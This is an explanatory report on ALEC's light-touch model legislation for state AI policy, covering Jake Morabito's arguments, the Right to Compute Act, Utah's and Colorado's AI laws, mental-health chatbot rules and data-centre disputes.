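# Jake Morabito and ALEC's Model Legislation for Light-Touch State AI Policy

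## Who are Jake Morabito and ALEC, and what do they mean by light-touch AI policy?

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a membership organisation of US state legislators. It publishes model policies, which are template bills, resolutions and statements of principle that legislators may introduce in their own states. Jake Morabito, who runs ALEC's technology work, has argued since 2023 for what ALEC calls light-touch regulation, in which states enforce existing law against harmful uses of artificial intelligence, amend that law where it has real gaps, and do not regulate the technology itself.

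When Morabito (2026) wrote *State AI Policy Toolkit*, Congress had passed no general AI statute, and state legislators were introducing their own AI bills. He put the number of state bills at around 130 in 2023 and well over 1,000 in 2025, about 118 of which became law.

### How ALEC makes a model policy

ALEC has more than 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a quarter of the national total. A board of state legislators governs it, and it has charitable tax status. Its stated principles of limited government, free markets and federalism place it on the American right, although it describes itself as nonpartisan. ALEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists mentoring "the next generation of conservative leaders" among the aims of ALEC Action, its advocacy partner.

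Legislators' dues cover very little of ALEC's budget. Common Dreams (2012) put dues at $50 a year and the budget at about $7 million, most of it from corporations and other outside sources. By 2025 ALEC's income had reached $14.5 million. Even if dues had doubled by then, 2,000 legislators would have contributed only about $200,000, between 1 and 2 per cent. Businesses, trade associations, foundations and individuals may all give money, but their shares are hard to work out because the annual report splits income by activity (63 per cent from programmes and memberships, 33 per cent from conferences and events), not by who paid. ALEC has also backed a court challenge to the IRS's demand that nonprofits disclose their donors.

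Companies and other organisations can join ALEC as private-sector members and serve with legislators on task forces, the committees that draft and vote on model legislation in one field. The Communications and Technology Task Force, which Morabito oversees, has nearly 200 members, according to ALEC's *Communications and Technology* page. Each draft needs a legislator as sponsor and must pass two separate votes, InfluenceWatch reports. ALEC's draft *Right of Publicity and Malicious Deepfake Act* opens by explaining that ALEC posts drafts online before a meeting, the task force debates and votes on them, and legislators on the board decide whether to give final approval. ALEC removes failed drafts from its website.

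The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, which would bar taxes aimed specifically at AI, followed this route in the summer of 2025. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted the text and that ALEC's public and private members had voted in Indianapolis to adopt it. ALEC reported that the meeting approved 44 model policies in all, which the board then finalised. Any legislator could then introduce the text in their home state.

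ALEC has tended to play down that last step. Its 2014 web page *Model Policy* called the models "academic documents for individual study" and left legislators to decide what suited their constituents. Legislators do decide, but ALEC wants the bills passed. It gives "Policy Champion" awards to politicians who sponsor successful legislation in line with selected models. Morabito's toolkit is in effect a manual for getting seven of the models introduced.

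### What Morabito argues in his own name

Before joining ALEC, Morabito was a legislative assistant to Darrell Issa, a Republican representative from California, and helped found the Congressional Smart Cities Caucus in 2018, according to his official biography, ALEC's *Jake Morabito*. He was later a programme manager at Software.org, the research foundation of the software trade group BSA, where his work included AI. By February 2023 he was at ALEC, writing a guide to ChatGPT for state lawmakers. ALEC podcast listings give his title as director of the technology task force in June 2023 and senior director by January 2025. He is now Senior Director of Policy, and ITIF's *Jake Morabito*, a speaker page at a Washington technology think tank, also lists ALEC's energy, environment and agriculture task force among his duties.

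Morabito's own views and ALEC's official policy overlap heavily but have different authors. He signed the 2023 regulatory comment and testimony described below and wrote the 2026 toolkit. ALEC's members adopted the resolution and model acts that he promotes in those documents.

The comment went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal telecommunications agency, which was asking in 2023 how to hold AI systems accountable. The Biden administration leaned towards audits and risk assessments. ALEC (2023) objected, over Morabito's signature, that these would raise compliance costs, keep challengers out of the market and so shelter the incumbents. The comment set out three principles for the agency to adopt:

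- Open-source models and voluntary transparency should build trust. If developers disclose when a product runs on AI, consumers can choose and outsiders can check that it works as advertised. Open models also spare small firms the cost of training their own. Morabito was firmer with government agencies, which he thought should clearly disclose any chatbot they use.
- Industry should lead on standards, since companies already have a commercial reason to earn trust.
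- Lawmakers should promote experiments through regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials of products that would otherwise break existing rules. Arizona and Utah already ran such programmes. A federal version could produce evidence about AI in "high-risk" settings such as health care, where lawmakers would otherwise be arguing from hypotheticals.

Morabito's main example of a voluntary standard was the Content Authenticity Initiative, in which Adobe, Canon, The New York Times Company and others are building tools to certify genuine images. He granted that bad actors would probably not opt in, but expected their images to look suspicious without a certificate. However, viewers can infer very little from a missing certificate until most genuine images carry one.

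Five months later, in *States Should Take a Light-Touch, Free-Market Approach to AI Governance*, Morabito (2023) made three recommendations to an AI task force of the Wisconsin Assembly. He said the state should inventory its existing legal authority before considering any new rule, fill any genuine gaps narrowly and with guardrails against government overreach, and not let talk of "existential threats to humanity" guide its policy.

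This argument depends mainly on the inventory of existing law. Morabito told the Wisconsin members that states can already act on fraud, discrimination, cybercrime, consumer protection and privacy, and a ban on fraud plainly still applies when the fraudster uses a chatbot. In the NTIA comment he had cited Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for the point that novel tools are not exempt from existing rules. Khan made that point in an essay headlined "We Must Regulate A.I.", so she evidently drew a different conclusion from it. The point establishes that a law applies, but not that a victim or regulator can detect and prove a violation. Morabito also gave the Wisconsin members no test for telling a real gap in the law from an imagined one.

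Morabito's case for restraint is mostly historical. In the toolkit, he traces the light-touch approach to the federal Telecommunications Act of 1996 and credits it with the growth of the American internet industry. In Wisconsin, he cited a Forbes ranking of the world's largest technology companies, in which 81 were American and only one of the top 20 was European. The ranking is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of other American advantages, such as deep capital markets and a large home market.

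In keeping with a light-touch approach, Morabito opposes mandatory licences for developers of large language models, risk tiers with compulsory audits, new regulatory agencies, and bans on AI in whole sectors. In *Resolving to Defend AI Innovation in the States*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that shares ALEC's outlook, suggested testing suspect bills by asking whether they put new obligations on a company before its product reaches the market.

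### What ALEC's members adopted in 2023

R Street was writing in support of a draft that ALEC's members adopted in August 2023, the *Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions and Enforcement of Existing Regulations*. The resolution is a one-page declaration that creates no enforceable rights or duties. A legislature that passes it endorses "permissionless innovation", the principle that a new technology may be used without prior approval unless someone shows a specific harm. The legislature also supports regulators who enforce anti-discrimination and other existing laws against the regulated entities that use AI, rejects attempts by federal, state or municipal government to ban AI or significantly curtail its advancement, and insists that any federal AI rules come from Congress and not from agencies.

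The text changed before ALEC adopted it. R Street's summary of the draft includes a clause saying that government does not need to impose diversity requirements on AI, which the adopted resolution lacks. In the same summary, the draft says that federal and state governments should not ban AI, and the final version adds municipal governments. The members therefore did more than approve the draft as it stood, although the two versions do not show who wanted the changes.

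ALEC's later description of the resolution goes slightly further than its text. *A Free-Market Blueprint for Emerging Tech*, which ALEC published the month after the vote, describes the resolution as reiterating that regulators "already enjoy sufficient authority" to enforce existing statutes. Members had voted to support enforcement, but the operative clauses don't address whether that authority is sufficient, which critics of light-touch regulation dispute.

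Two deepfake acts followed at the end of the year, and Morabito regularly cites them as examples of justified AI laws. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or recording that passes for a real one. In June, Morabito had mainly proposed voluntary certification to deal with deepfakes, but by November he was telling Wisconsin about two drafts that would update criminal and civil statutes. The Stop Deepfake CSAM Act covers child sexual abuse material and became final on 22 December 2023, according to ALEC Exposed's *Stop Deepfake CSAM Act* (2023), part of a critics' archive of ALEC texts. The Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act covers sexual images of identifiable people spread without their consent.

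Both acts extend laws that most states already had, so that an offender cannot escape liability by arguing that software made or altered the picture. The CSAM act's definition of a deepfake depends on whether the media would falsely appear authentic to "a reasonable observer". The target is the person who possesses or distributes the material, and Morabito calls the drafting "surgical" because it gives government agencies no more power than they need for that purpose.

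The intimate-image act puts little burden on online platforms. In the copy that Common Dreams (2023) preserved, one clause bars any reading that would make an online service liable for content someone else provided. Federal law already gives platforms much the same protection, so the clause may change little in court. Congress later imposed a stricter duty through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's notice.

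Morabito points out that at least 46 states have enacted laws on one or both kinds of deepfake. This is good evidence that narrow laws can pass, but weak evidence of ALEC's influence. Virginia, his case study, amended its revenge-pornography statute in 2019, four years before ALEC had a model bill on deepfakes.

### Who shapes the AI models

The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group that has followed ALEC for more than a decade, regards ALEC as a way for business to write state law. In *Right-Wing Bill Mill Meeting Centers Voter Suppression, Protecting Data Centers*, its reporter Armiak (2026) calls ALEC "a pay-to-play operation" where corporate lobbyists and legislators write model bills behind closed doors. ALEC has been answering this charge for years. When Education Week (2012) raised it with Adam Peshek, then director of ALEC's education task force, he replied that much of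 ALEC's role was to be a clearinghouse for policies individual states had come up with. ALEC's rules also give the final vote to legislators on the board.

The "closed doors" description fits ALEC's debates but not its drafts. In July 2025 the Center for Media and Democracy itself published a list of the models up for a vote that week, including three AI acts. But when a Watchdog.org reporter sat in on a technology task force meeting some years ago, it was under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what, according to *Private sector spars over Internet regulations, net neutrality at ALEC meeting*. ALEC also tends to delete failed drafts, which makes it hard for outsiders to see what the members turned down.

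It is also hard to establish which technology companies currently fund the task force or sit on it. Most of the names ALEC publishes are those of trade groups. Its Private Enterprise Advisory Council includes NetChoice and the Information Technology Industry Council, both of which represent technology companies. Minutes that ALEC circulated in 2010 list an AT&T executive as the task force's private-sector chair and the software company SAP as a new member. Armiak reports that Meta exhibited AI wearables at the 2026 annual meeting, but this does not show that Meta helped draft model legislation.

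NetChoice has the closest visible ties to ALEC. Steve DelBianco, its long-time head, is the advisory council's immediate past chair, and he spoke about data centres at the 2026 meeting, according to ALEC's *Record Breaking Attendance in Orlando*. NetChoice also says ALEC once named it "Private Sector Member of the Year". It campaigns for the deepfake acts too. NetChoice (2026) recommends both to state policymakers under ALEC's exact titles, and in May 2025 it urged a congressional subcommittee to take up the one on child abuse material. The acts punish users and spare platforms, which gives a trade group for online companies good reason to support them. It is not known whether NetChoice wrote either act or only endorsed it.

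Two of the later model AI bills have clearer origins, and neither came from a technology company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted the tax act, which supports the critics' point that outside groups write bills for legislators to carry. Morabito says the Right to Compute Act, which would limit state restrictions on computing, was partly inspired by a 2025 Montana statute, which is the kind of borrowing Peshek described.

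The industry does not always want the same thing, either. DelBianco, in remarks that NetChoice republished, described "extended debates between heavily regulated industries and new online companies" at an earlier ALEC meeting. In its 2023 NTIA comment, ALEC held up the voluntary principles of Microsoft, Google, IBM and BSA (whose foundation had employed Morabito) as examples of industry-led standards. But it opposed proposals from Sam Altman of OpenAI for an international AI regulatory agency and from Brad Smith of Microsoft for a federal agency to license highly capable systems. Industry has votes on the task force and a strong interest in the result, but in 2023 ALEC was asking for less regulation than two of the leading AI companies were publicly requesting.

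## What would ALEC's model AI laws do?

ALEC's 2023 resolution asked legislatures to endorse a set of principles, which its later model acts would write into law. The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would create an office to study a state's AI rules and relax some of them for selected companies. The Right to Compute Act would go much further by making many restrictions on computing hard for a state or county to defend in court.

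### An office to study the rules and relax them

Under ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, the attorney general appoints a director to run an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office advises the legislature and has no general power to regulate AI. Its main tasks are to survey existing law and run a "learning laboratory" for companies with AI products.

The act provides for two inventories. One covers the state's own use of AI: for each system, an agency lists the vendor, the purpose, the data, the cost, whether the system makes decisions without a human, and whether anyone has checked it for bias. Each agency "may" compile this list, so an agency could skip it to avoid reporting something embarrassing. The other inventory, which is compulsory, covers existing law. The office must review the state's AI-related statutes, regulations and executive orders, judge whether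 each achieves its purpose without impeding the technology, and identify gaps.

The model act includes a test for what counts as a real gap in the law, which Morabito's Wisconsin testimony did not. A gap counts only where the law fails to prevent or remedy "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable" harm from a particular use of AI.

Each adjective limits which harms count. "Substantial" may exclude small losses spread over many people, and "non-speculative" excludes most of the dangers that researchers expect from more capable systems but that have not yet occurred. "Concrete" makes it hard to count diffuse effects such as falling trust in genuine recordings. "Redressable", read literally, excludes harms that no court order or payment could put right, including the worst harms. The wording resembles the test federal courts use to decide who may sue. That test suits courts because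 they settle disputes about particular injuries, but legislatures often act on a risk before anyone gets hurt, as they do with building codes.

The word "prevent" leaves the office some room to recommend action before anyone is harmed, and the laboratory may study any risk it chooses. But the act sets no matching threshold for regulatory barriers, so the office can recommend removing a rule without showing that its burdens are substantial or concrete.

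The laboratory studies one chosen topic at a time. The office invites companies or open-source projects to participate and reports its findings to the legislature each year. A participant can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that may reduce civil fines, allow time to fix a violation before penalties apply, or change when the company owes users restitution. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and a plan to limit the risks, and that the potential benefits "may outweigh" those risks. The contract limits the users and area the test can cover, every law it does not expressly waive still applies, and the office can expel a participant at any time.

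An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12 months. The act expires after one year unless the legislature renews it for another year. Since the office must write rules and recruit participants before it signs any agreements, a full-length agreement would run past the act's original expiration date. The act has no clause on what happens to a running agreement if the office closes.

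### What ALEC left out of Utah's law

ALEC took most of this design from Utah. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), known as SB 149, has nearly identical mitigation provisions and was also originally set to expire after one year. ALEC's version places the office under the attorney general instead of the Department of Commerce, adds the inventories and makes open-source projects eligible.

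ALEC also dropped the part of SB 149 that imposes duties on businesses generally. In Utah, a company cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection charge by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. A business covered by the state's consumer laws must tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or in a message before a written exchange. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

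ALEC (2024) praised these "reasonable transparency requirements" in an article honouring the bill's sponsors, although its own model already lacked them. Under ALEC's version, only companies in the laboratory would have to make disclosures, and the office would set the terms.

Utah's office chose mental health as its first topic in the summer of 2024. According to Morabito, its recommendations inspired HB 452, a 2025 law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. So the first major result of an office that ALEC promotes as a way to remove regulatory barriers was a new regulation. Morabito counts this as a success, and it fits his argument that states should study a specific use and then legislate narrowly. But it is only one case, from a state that had already passed general disclosure rules.

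Utah has kept the office open well past its original closing date of May 2025. HB 320, a bill from the Utah Legislature (2026) to revise the programme, lists an end date of July 2027. It also provides for "joint interpretation agreements", in which the office and an agency clarify how an existing law applies to a company's AI product. These agreements would help companies that need clarity about the law more than an exemption from it. The need for them also suggests that existing law is harder to enforce against AI than ALEC's slogan implies.

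### The right to compute

The operative clause of ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* requires government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is essentially strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which courts normally reserve for matters such as censorship and racial classification. For ordinary economic rules, a government usually needs only a rational reason.

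The act defines computational resources as any tools, systems or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that facilitate computing or the storage, transmission or use of information. This covers software, algorithms, sensors and networks. Read literally, it also covers a filing cabinet, which is an analog tool for storing information. "Government actions" include laws, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices at every level of state and local government, so a school district's ban on pupils' phones would arguably have to pass the act's test.

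The act lists four examples of a compelling interest:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes;
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, such as noise that unreasonably disturbs the neighbours.

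The list is open, so a court could recognise other purposes. Even when a purpose is listed, a government must show that the particular measure is necessary and narrow.

Most of this text comes from the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, but ALEC's version omits an important section. When a critical AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, Montana requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ALEC's version only lists such a duty among those a state may impose, so a legislature that copied it would adopt the right to compute without requiring operators to develop a policy.

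The safeguard is modest, though, because the operator may write the policy after deploying the system, and the act has no penalty for failing to write one. Legislators replaced a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" with the risk policy, as the bill's amended title shows.

### How a county ban would fare

Suppose a rural county bans new data centres because residents fear noise, higher electricity bills and falling water levels in their wells. Without a right-to-compute law, courts generally presume that such a ban is valid. A developer who sues must prove that the county exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily, and the county needs only a plausible reason for the ban.

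With ALEC's act in force, the developer would first have to show that the ban restricts the lawful use of computational resources. The county would then have to prove that the ban was justified. It has a promising argument about noise, because the act's list of compelling interests includes preventing nuisances as well as stopping them. But a total ban is hard to call narrowly tailored when a decibel limit or a minimum distance from houses might solve the problem. The list doesn't mention electricity prices or water. The county could argue that both are compelling interests, but it would need evidence of the harm and a reason why a special electricity tariff or a limit on pumping would not be enough. A court would probably strike down the ban but uphold the noise limit.

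The county could still argue that it is regulating land, and that nobody owns or uses a data centre that hasn't been built. It might also argue that a use the zoning code forbids isn't "lawful", but a court that accepted this would leave the act with almost no effect.

Neither New Hampshire's HB1124 nor ALEC's model delays a rule until somebody approves it, so in practice a government would have to justify the rule when someone challenged it. Morabito (2026), in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, overstated the mechanism by telling New Hampshire legislators that government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". The New Hampshire bill creates no express right to sue and no damages, so a challenger would have to rely on the state's general procedures, although Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”*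 (2026) describes the bill as an "avenue for redress".

### Which restrictions, and which lawmakers?

ALEC's text is somewhat unclear about how much it covers. The findings in its second section apply strict scrutiny to "any restrictions" on computing. The operative third section follows its reference to restricting computing with the phrase "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could treat that phrase as a condition, so that a challenger must prove an infringement of those rights before the burden shifts. It could also treat the phrase as a description, meaning that every restriction on computing infringes those rights. The grammar allows either reading, but operative text usually prevails over findings, which favours the narrower one.

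Even the narrower reading would change the law, because courts rarely apply strict scrutiny to ordinary limits on the use of property. Morabito's toolkit is based on the wider reading. New Hampshire's drafters removed most of the doubt about which reading applies. Their bill, as reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), bars any restriction on lawful computing that fails the test, even if it infringes no other right.

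The act would mainly constrain counties, cities and agencies, which have to obey state statutes. It would do less to constrain the legislature that passes it. ALEC's definition of a government entity includes every branch of state government, but one legislature generally cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. If a state adopted the act in 2027 and passed an AI licensing law in 2029, the licensing law could override it. Legislators also cannot settle what their state constitution means by announcing a finding about it, because courts decide that.

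This limit is explicit in the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, HB 392, which applies to local governments and state agencies but exempts the general assembly. A constitutional amendment could bind later legislators. New Hampshire considered one in 2025, but the House killed it, according to *Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation group. They also argue that a right to compute would give Coloradans a defence against their state's AI law. A constitutional right might, but an ordinary statute gives no dependable defence against another statute from the same legislature.

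### The record in the states and the "blank check" dispute

In New Hampshire, the House committee voted 15–0 in favour of HB 1124, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee then voted 5–0 to refer it to interim study, and the Senate agreed on 14 May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). That stopped the bill for the session. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), an advocacy group's tracking page, lists 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour. People who send testimony are not a sample of the public, but the submissions show opposition that the House committee's unanimous vote did not reflect.

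An Ohio House committee reported an amended HB 392 on 10 June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows no floor vote after that. South Carolina has a similar bill, and one in Idaho failed in committee. Montana was still the only state with a right-to-compute law in April, when ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) urged the Senate to act.

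Supporters fear rules based on computing power itself. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that critics think such laws would mainly help big corporations by limiting what states and local governments can do about AI projects.

Morabito replies that the act is no "blank check" for technology companies and points to the four listed interests. He is right that fraud would remain illegal and that a state could still act against deepfakes. Reason Foundation supports the idea but thinks the exceptions are too generous. Its *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* warns that hostile localities could use the public-nuisance exception against data centres after companies have built them.

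But the reply mostly concerns illegal conduct, and much of the opposition to data centres is to lawful conduct that burdens the neighbours. The chilling effect is also partly intended. Morabito told the New Hampshire committee that the bill would place "a high bar" on regulation beyond proven concerns. A small county that cannot afford a long lawsuit may decide not to pass a rule that might be challenged.

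### Taxes and therapy chatbots

The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act of 2025 is likewise meant to discourage special rules for AI, in this case in taxation. Morabito says it identifies five tax practices to avoid: taxing the computing power behind AI, taxing AI services that customers reach remotely, adding charges to AI subscriptions, treating income from AI differently from other income, and taxing AI services as telecommunications. States could still tax AI companies the same way as comparable businesses.

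Morabito illustrates the danger with a 2023 New York bill that would impose a surcharge on corporations that replace workers with machinery, algorithms or computer applications. The bill doesn't fit neatly into any of the five categories, because it would tax companies for replacing workers and would apply to ordinary machines as well as AI.

Two more proposals went to ALEC's annual meeting in July 2026, where members approved 74 model policies, 61 of them new, according to ALEC (2026). ALEC's draft *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, posted before the vote, requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose at the first interaction that it is not human. It also bars suppliers from selling users' health information or conversations, but its enforcement section covers only the disclosure rule, with fines of up to $2,000 for knowing and wilful violations.

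The draft makes a supplier liable for harm only if it acted with gross negligence or wilful or wanton disregard for safety, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A supplier that registers with the state and follows a responsible-use policy it writes itself also gets a complete defence against claims over the chatbot's design or output, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The policy must explain the product's purposes and limits, how the supplier will respond when it learns of an acute risk to a user, and how users can report problems.

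The safe harbour departs from ALEC's usual position that existing law should apply to AI as it does to everything else. Under existing law, someone injured by a careless company can often sue for ordinary negligence, and the safe harbour would remove that claim.

The draft also covers only products that suppliers "clearly and frequently" market for therapy or for managing mental health conditions, so it would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that isn't marketed that way. Morabito's toolkit mentions lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of two teenagers, at a time when more people were turning to general-purpose chatbots for companionship and therapy.

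### Data centres

The other July proposal, ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*, is a statement of principles. It rejects bans and moratoria on data centres and would leave disputes over noise and lighting to nuisance law. It favours automatic approval for projects that certify compliance with fixed standards, and for applications that officials have not decided by a set deadline. It would also exempt a project from later zoning changes once the developer has committed money and filed a site plan.

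The accord is less friendly to the industry on costs. It holds that large users should pay for the grid upgrades they require, and that regulators may set separate tariffs that recover money even if a data centre later leaves. It also opposes special tax breaks, consistent with the tax act's neutrality requirement. State legislators have been moving the same way. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 per cent of the data-centre bills in 2026 legislatures would introduce or increase incentives, down from 32 per cent in Bernard's earlier set.

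Cost rules may not win over many opponents of data centres. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres, but only 15 per cent of those opponents mentioned utility bills or energy costs. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had imposed bans or restrictions and New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

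The November elections added to the pressure. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest such wave on record. *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (Canary Media, 2026) reports that voters approved dozens of measures against data centres and that Democrats who had campaigned on limiting development won races for Congress and governor. A poll majority of this size and dozens of local votes are hard to dismiss as the "transient political pressure" that the accord warns should not shape rules.

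Gearino (2026) describes Ohio as the centre of the movement in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*. Ohio's HB 392 would forbid local governments to "enforce, or maintain" restrictions on computing that fail its test. If the bill passed, localities that had already restricted data centres would have to defend those limits under the new standard.

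## Why does ALEC oppose Colorado's AI discrimination law and California's SB 1047?

Morabito's clearest examples of what states should avoid are two bills from 2024. Colorado legislators wrote SB 24-205 to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. California legislators passed SB 1047 to prevent disasters involving the most capable AI models. Both bills put duties on companies before anyone is harmed, whereas Morabito wants states to act against harmful conduct, mostly under existing laws.

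### What Colorado asked of companies

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about employment, education, lending, housing, insurance or health care.

Developers who build such systems and deployers who use them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a protected group caused by the use of an automated system. A developer who met the act's specific requirements, such as giving deployers specified information about the system, was presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The attorney general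 could still try to prove otherwise.

Deployers had the longer list of duties. HR Dive reported that an employer using AI in hiring needed a risk management programme and had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any modification. It also had to notify applicants and publish a statement about its systems. According to an overview on the New Mexico Legislature's website, a deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

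Under the main provision of ALEC's *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act*, every existing ban on discrimination in the state code applies "with full force and effect" whatever technology someone uses to discriminate. The act creates no duty to test a system, notify anyone or keep records, and it leaves burdens of proof and remedies unchanged.

It also contains a safe harbour for developers, who are liable only if they intentionally engage in, direct or knowingly assist the discrimination. This could change existing law, depending on how a state drafts it. In a stand-alone act, the safe harbour limits liability "under this Act", and the act itself creates little or no liability. But ALEC also offers text to insert into each civil-rights chapter, where the safe harbour limits a developer's liability under the whole chapter.

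American civil-rights law often allows claims over practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant pursue such a claim against a hiring-software company in *Mobley v. Workday*, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. ALEC's second version could block a similar claim under state law.

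### One applicant under both laws

Suppose a Denver company with 400 employees uses software to score job applications, and its managers read only the top 20. The software has learned to favour recent graduates, which pushes older applicants down the list. A well-qualified woman of 58 applies and gets a rejection email.

If SB 24-205 had taken effect, then before she applied, the developer would have had to tell the employer about the software's known risks, and the employer would have had to assess whether using it risked discrimination. The employer would also have had to tell her that it was using AI. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. These duties would not have guaranteed a fair result. The employer could have done the assessment without an outside auditor and might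 have missed the problem.

Under ALEC's act, the employer has the same duty not to discriminate by age that it had before it bought the software. The applicant can complain to the state's civil-rights agency or sue, and the employer can't avoid liability by blaming the software. But she first has to suspect that something went wrong, and she may not know that software scored her. The best evidence of bias is the scores of hundreds of other applicants, which the employer and the developer hold. A court can order them to hand over the data, but usually only once she has a claim strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

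### Compliance costs and hidden bias

Morabito objects mainly to the cost. In the toolkit, he extends his 2023 argument against compulsory audits to laws like Colorado's. He argues that developers, distributors and deployers would all have to pay for risk assessments, which would favour "Big Tech" over smaller rivals. That is plausible, because a large company can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. But Morabito does not estimate those costs, and SB 24-205 exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and impact assessments. Small developers had no such exemption, so his argument is stronger for an AI start-up than for a small shop that buys its product.

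Others besides ALEC thought Colorado's law had problems. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general who would have enforced it, said in August 2025 that it needed fixing.

Morabito also argues that existing civil-rights law is often sufficient. The Workday case gives him some support, since a court applied decades-old statutes to hiring software. It is weaker evidence that ordinary applicants can use those statutes. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success, a pattern that someone with a single rejection couldn't point to.

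Civil-rights groups want companies to look for bias themselves. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023) drafted a rival model bill that requires developers and deployers to complete a short evaluation of whether harm is plausible, and to hire an independent auditor if it is. This partly answers the cost objection, because a company with a low-risk product could stop after the short evaluation. The bill also addresses bias that notices to individuals cannot reveal. The Denver applicant might learn from an explanation that the software counted her graduation date, but only a comparison across many applicants would show that the software disadvantages older people.

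### How Colorado replaced its law

SB 24-205 never took effect. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. During that session, Senator Baisley introduced SB25B-008, which would have repealed the law and replaced it with ALEC's model. The bill, *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025), shares its title and most of its wording with ALEC's model.

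A Senate committee voted three to two against advancing SB25B-008 on 21 August 2025 and then postponed it indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025). Morabito's 2026 toolkit doesn't mention this failure when it features the bill as a "proposed solution" that mirrors ALEC's model.

In April 2026, a few months after President Trump criticised SB 24-205 in an executive order, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. The challengers raised free-speech objections. According to Gibson (2026) in *xAI v. Weiser*, they also argued that some disparities in outputs are inevitable, so companies would tune their systems by demographic group to avoid liability. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the court suspended enforcement in April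 after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause.

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would give the Denver applicant less than SB 24-205 promised but more than ALEC's act offers. The employer must give notice that it uses an automated tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how she can find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. She can correct factual errors, but not the score itself, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".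 The law does not require anyone to test the tool for bias.

SB 26-189 also contains ALEC's central principle that using automated technology does not excuse or justify a violation of anti-discrimination law. Legislators evidently saw no conflict between that principle and a duty to disclose, and Baisley himself co-sponsored the bill. The bill limits developers' liability for discrimination to cases where the deployer used the product as intended, marketed or contracted, but unlike ALEC's safe harbour, it does not require proof that the developer knew about the discrimination.

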